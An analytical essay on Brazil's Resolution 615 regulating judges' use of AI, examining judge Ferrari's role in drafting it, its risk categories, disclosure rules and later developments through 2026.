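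The CNJ created the group through an order, *Portaria Presidência n. 338, de 30 de novembro de 2023* (2023), to revise Resolution 332 and propose which uses of generative AI to permit, regulate or prohibit. The group grew to 30 members under Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello Filho, a CNJ member. The order lists twelve as judges, including Ferrari and George Marmelstein, whose courses on legal writing she recommends. The others included five professors, several practising lawyers, a public defender, a prosecutor and the Supreme Court's head of information technology.

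Ferrari joined on 31 January 2024, when a CNJ order enlarged the group. The order places her in the First Region, apparently by mistake. It assigns her no particular task, and no known record links her to any provision of the rules. The Berkeley article describes her only as a member.

Parts of the final text, the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), resemble her earlier work. Auditors can examine a system without unrestricted access to its source code, which fits her 2019 argument that the code of a learning system explains little. Courts must assess a tool's risks, preferably during testing, and withdraw it if they cannot remove a discriminatory bias. But they have to make its results explainable only where technically possible, so the problem Ferrari considered unsolved remains open. Other members were also specialists in AI or data protection, and any of them could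 have proposed these provisions.

The CNJ (2024) draft of September 2024 would only have amended Resolution 332. The council discussed it at a public hearing from 25 to 27 September, where outside organisations, including Data Privacy Brasil (2025), suggested changes. A revised draft from the CNJ (2025), dated 13 December, already contained several of the final text's founding principles word for word. The council approved the resolution on 18 February 2025, and Bandeira de Mello promised that nobody would be "judged by a robot". The new rules replaced Resolution 332 in July, and courts had until March 2026 to adapt their existing systems.

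### Two levels of risk

Resolution 615 bans some uses of AI and sorts the rest into two levels of risk. A judge may use a private chatbot only for lower-risk tasks.

| Category | Examples | Private chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Predicting reoffending from a person's traits or behaviour; ranking people to judge whether their testimony is plausible; recognising emotions from biometric data | No |
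| High risk | Weighing evidence; deciding whether facts amount to a crime; reaching a conclusion on how the law applies to the facts | No |
| Low risk | Summarising documents; transcribing hearings; finding precedents; drafting text on a judge's instructions | Yes, on conditions |

High-risk tools need regular audits, continuous monitoring and an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights. Under the first ban, a Brazilian judge could not base a sentence on a COMPAS score, as the Wisconsin judge did.

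Ferrari and colleagues describe three levels (low, medium and high), but the resolution has no medium level. They may have carried over the three-step scale they use for predictive AI elsewhere in the article.

They also write that judges may not ask generative AI what to decide. This is true of private chatbots, but the rule for the courts' own systems is looser. Using AI to conclude how the law applies to a case is classed as high-risk rather than banned, so a court could build a tool that suggests an outcome, provided the judge reviews the suggestion and is free to reject it.

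### The five choices in the Oxford essay

In the Oxford essay, published in December 2025, Ferrari defends five choices in the resolution. The essay does not mention that she helped to draft the rules, though the Berkeley article discloses this twice. The omission doesn't make her arguments wrong, but readers should know that she is defending work she took part in.

The resolution prefers tools that courts provide but lets judges subscribe to commercial ones. Ferrari argues that banning commercial tools would have sacrificed progress, since judges already used them and judges' training schools already taught them. A ban would also have been hard to enforce, because it is difficult to detect when a skilled user has relied on AI. This difficulty is a good argument against a ban, but it also counts against the conditions that the CNJ adopted instead, since a court that cannot detect when a judge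 has used a chatbot cannot easily tell whether the judge followed the rules for it.

The permission is narrower than Ferrari's term "dual-track" suggests. As she notes, judges may subscribe only if their court offers no AI tool trained and customised for the judiciary. Fewer judges will probably qualify as courts build more tools.

Her main example of a court-built tool is ChatJT, which the labour courts launched in March 2025. It draws on all their decisions and can read the files of pending cases, which Ferrari says reduces hallucinations. By November 2025 it had more than 26,000 users and over a million conversations, or roughly 40 per user. Users had created nearly 17,000 custom assistants for particular tasks and shared about 430 of them with colleagues. The three most popular assistants search case law, write legal summaries and draft headnotes, the short summaries at the top of appeal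 rulings. ChatJT is optional, so this much use suggests that judges and staff find it helpful, but Ferrari gives no figures for how often it makes mistakes.

Other courts have their own systems. ASSIS, at the Rio de Janeiro state court, drafts rulings and summaries from case files. Logos does similar work at the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional questions. The Supreme Court uses MARIA to draft summaries and headnotes. Resolution 615 does not bind the Supreme Court, because the CNJ has no authority over that court.

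Judges who use private tools remain fully responsible for their decisions and for the information in them. Ferrari writes that the resolution sets no equivalent rule for institutional systems, and that this encourages judges to use them. However, Article 20 repeats the rule in almost the same words for generative tools that courts buy. The difference could apply only to tools that courts build themselves, and even there the judge has the final say. The CNJ was right to limit the difference, since a judge should not be able to blame the court's software for a bad ruling.

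Ferrari says that judges and staff must complete training before they use AI tools, whether they subscribe privately or the court buys them. The resolution requires this for private subscriptions. For tools that courts buy, it requires the courts to offer training beforehand but doesn't require every user to complete it. Ferrari describes the courses as practical and demanding. She took two, each lasting several full days.

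Judges may not give a private tool confidential documents unless they first anonymise them or use safeguards that effectively protect the data. The company behind the tool needs express authorisation to train its models on what judges submit.

A judge who drafts a ruling with generative AI can choose whether to say so in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

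### A file with health records

Suppose a judge hearing a disability benefit claim wants to use a private chatbot to help with 600 pages of documents, many of them medical. If the court has a suitable tool of its own, the judge should use that instead. If it doesn't, the judge needs the required training and a provider that will not train its models on those documents.

The clause on private tools restricts confidential data without mentioning health records, and Brazilian court files are generally open to the public. Ferrari still reads the clause as protecting sensitive information such as medical conditions, which is the safer interpretation. Deleting the claimant's name would not be enough to anonymise the records, because the resolution defines anonymisation as removing any direct or indirect link to an identifiable person. In a small town, a rare diagnosis and the date of an accident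 may identify someone. Anonymising 600 pages by hand could take longer than reading them, so the judge would probably need anonymisation software, which the resolution counts as low-risk.

The judge could then ask the chatbot for a timeline of the illness, since summaries are also low-risk. The judge could not ask whether the medical reports prove that the claimant cannot work, because a private tool is not allowed to weigh evidence. In practice the two tasks are hard to separate, since a timeline that leaves out a relapse can affect the ruling as much as an open opinion on the evidence. The judge therefore has to check the timeline against the file, and is responsible for the ruling if it is wrong.

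Afterwards the judge has to tell the court about using the chatbot. The ruling doesn't have to mention it, so the claimant may never learn that a private company processed a version of the medical records.

### Whether to tell the parties

Ferrari has told the public more about her own use of AI than the resolution requires. She has written that she regularly uses generative AI to check grammar and restructure text, and occasionally to brainstorm, but that she does not disclose this in her rulings.

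Her general argument is that Brazilian judges have never had to describe everything that went into a decision, such as conversations with colleagues or the secondary sources they read. Singling out AI, she says, might stigmatise it and suggest that the ruling is less legitimate. Ferrari also doesn't disclose her own use because neither her court nor the judiciary as a whole has a consistent practice, and disclosure by individual judges might give litigants uneven expectations.

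But parties cannot contest the use of AI if they do not know about it, and one of the resolution's principles is that an AI system's results can be questioned. Ferrari does not address this objection directly. She could reply that judges must give reasons for their rulings whether or not they use AI, and that parties appeal against those reasons. A lawyer can expose an invented precedent without knowing whether AI produced it.

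This reply is convincing for grammar checks but less so for summaries of evidence, which may omit something that the ruling doesn't show is missing. A claimant who knew about the timeline would have a reason to ask what it left out. The comparison with a colleague also fails here, because talking to another judge does not send a file to a private company. Outside researchers testing for bias would need to know which rulings involved AI, and an internal log helps them only if courts publish data from it.

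Ferrari's point about consistency is the least convincing. No common practice will develop if every judge waits for one, and the working group could have proposed one. A national rule could require disclosure when AI has summarised evidence or drafted the reasoning, but not when it has corrected the prose. Most of the uses Ferrari describes would then need no disclosure, though brainstorming might need it if it affected the substance of a ruling.

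The log is also less complete than the essay implies. Ferrari writes that "the system knows when AI has been used", which can be true of a tool connected to the court's software. But a private chatbot runs in another window or on a phone, and the court receives only the finished text. The resolution partly addresses this by requiring judges with private subscriptions to report their use to the court, which passes the information to a national committee. These reports still depend on the judge, however, and one who breaks the rules has little reason to file them.

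A court could add a compulsory question about AI to the page where judges file their rulings. This would make the reports more regular but would still rely on judges' honesty. The court could also buy access to commercial models and have judges use them through its own system, which would record each use automatically. The second option seems better and fits the resolution's preference for access that courts provide and monitor.

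### Comparing Brazil, China and the United States

"JudgeGPT" compares these rules with developments in two other countries. Ferrari and colleagues look at the use of AI in judges' core work, in court management and in dealings with the public. They acknowledge that only the Brazilian part draws on personal experience, while the other two rely on public documents and secondary literature.

They attribute Brazil's progress to electronic records and strong central governance. Besides the generative tools, they describe Athos, a predictive system at the Superior Court of Justice that groups appeals raising the same legal question. The court used Athos for 40% of the new recurring questions it formally recognised in 2020 and 2021. They also credit Athos with helping to reduce caseloads, since by mid-2021 more than 350,000 cases had ended in lower courts without reaching the Superior Court. They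 do not estimate how many would have ended there without Athos.

Some tools serve the public, including two at federal courts in Ferrari's region. During the pandemic, the federal court in Espírito Santo launched a WhatsApp assistant that explained who qualified for emergency aid, to reduce unnecessary claims. One federal trial court in Rio de Janeiro has an assistant called Justa, which gives people updates on their cases.

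Chinese courts have gone further in using AI to supervise judges. One system, introduced in 2015, finds similar past cases and can suggest outcomes. FaXin, a national legal model introduced in 2024, alerts supervisors when a judge departs from its recommendation, and these departures count in the judge's performance review. Resolution 615, by contrast, prohibits AI systems from binding judges in any way.

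The United States has moved more cautiously, partly because of its experience with risk scores and with invented citations in court filings. Its courts are also more decentralised, so they have relied mostly on local experiments rather than national systems.

The article criticizes China because litigants there see the final judgment but not the data or algorithms that influenced it. This criticism applies partly to Brazil, where Resolution 615 lets judges choose whether to disclose AI use in their rulings, so a litigant may not even know that the judge used AI. The article's account of the resolution doesn't mention that disclosure is optional.

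### The rules in 2026

The CNJ has amended the resolution once, in March 2026, changing only the article on the membership of the national AI committee. Disclosure remains optional. Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, reported in November on a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for state judges. According to the manual, judges may use AI at almost every stage of preparing a decision without expressly telling the parties.

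Putting the rules into practice has taken time. The CNJ appointed the committee in August 2025 through *Portaria nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025). In November, according to CNJ minutes (2025), the committee was still preparing guidance on prompts and had only just asked courts to list their AI projects.

Most judges who use AI appear to share Ferrari's reticence. Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of it, according to CNJ data reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). Some are open about it outside their rulings. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he moved to a civil vara only because he was willing to use AI on its huge, repetitive caseload, and that he and his staff always check the results.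 But checking can fail, as when a Santa Catarina court published an order with the instructions to the AI still in the text (Pedrosa, 2026, *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial*).

Outside assessments of the resolution are mixed. Monteiro and Lins, in *Governança algorítmica no Judiciário*, call it a relevant attempt to regulate AI but critically examine its treatment of personal data. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?*, argue that it still leaves decisive stages of judging uncontrolled. The disability case is an example, because a summary counts as low-risk even when it determines which evidence gets the judge's attention.

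In *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário*, Brochado and Soares (2026) raise concerns about the limits of self-regulation by the judiciary. The committee's original voting rules support those concerns. Members from the CNJ, the courts, the judges' schools and the judges' associations could vote, while members from the bar, the prosecution service, the public defenders and civil society could only speak, so the people most likely to want disclosure had no vote on how to supervise it.

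In July 2026 the Amazonas state court went further than the national rules by requiring judges and staff to declare any AI use that influences the content of a decision, as Júnior (2026) reported in *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado*. Those who don't risk warnings or disciplinary proceedings. The declaration is part of the court's case-processing system, and the rule exempts text correction, formatting, translation and summaries for organisational purposes. This is close to the coordinated practice that Ferrari said was missing, although it helps the parties only if they can see the declaration. Under such a rule, she could still use AI to correct her grammar without declaring it, but she would probably have to declare using it to brainstorm about the substance of a case.
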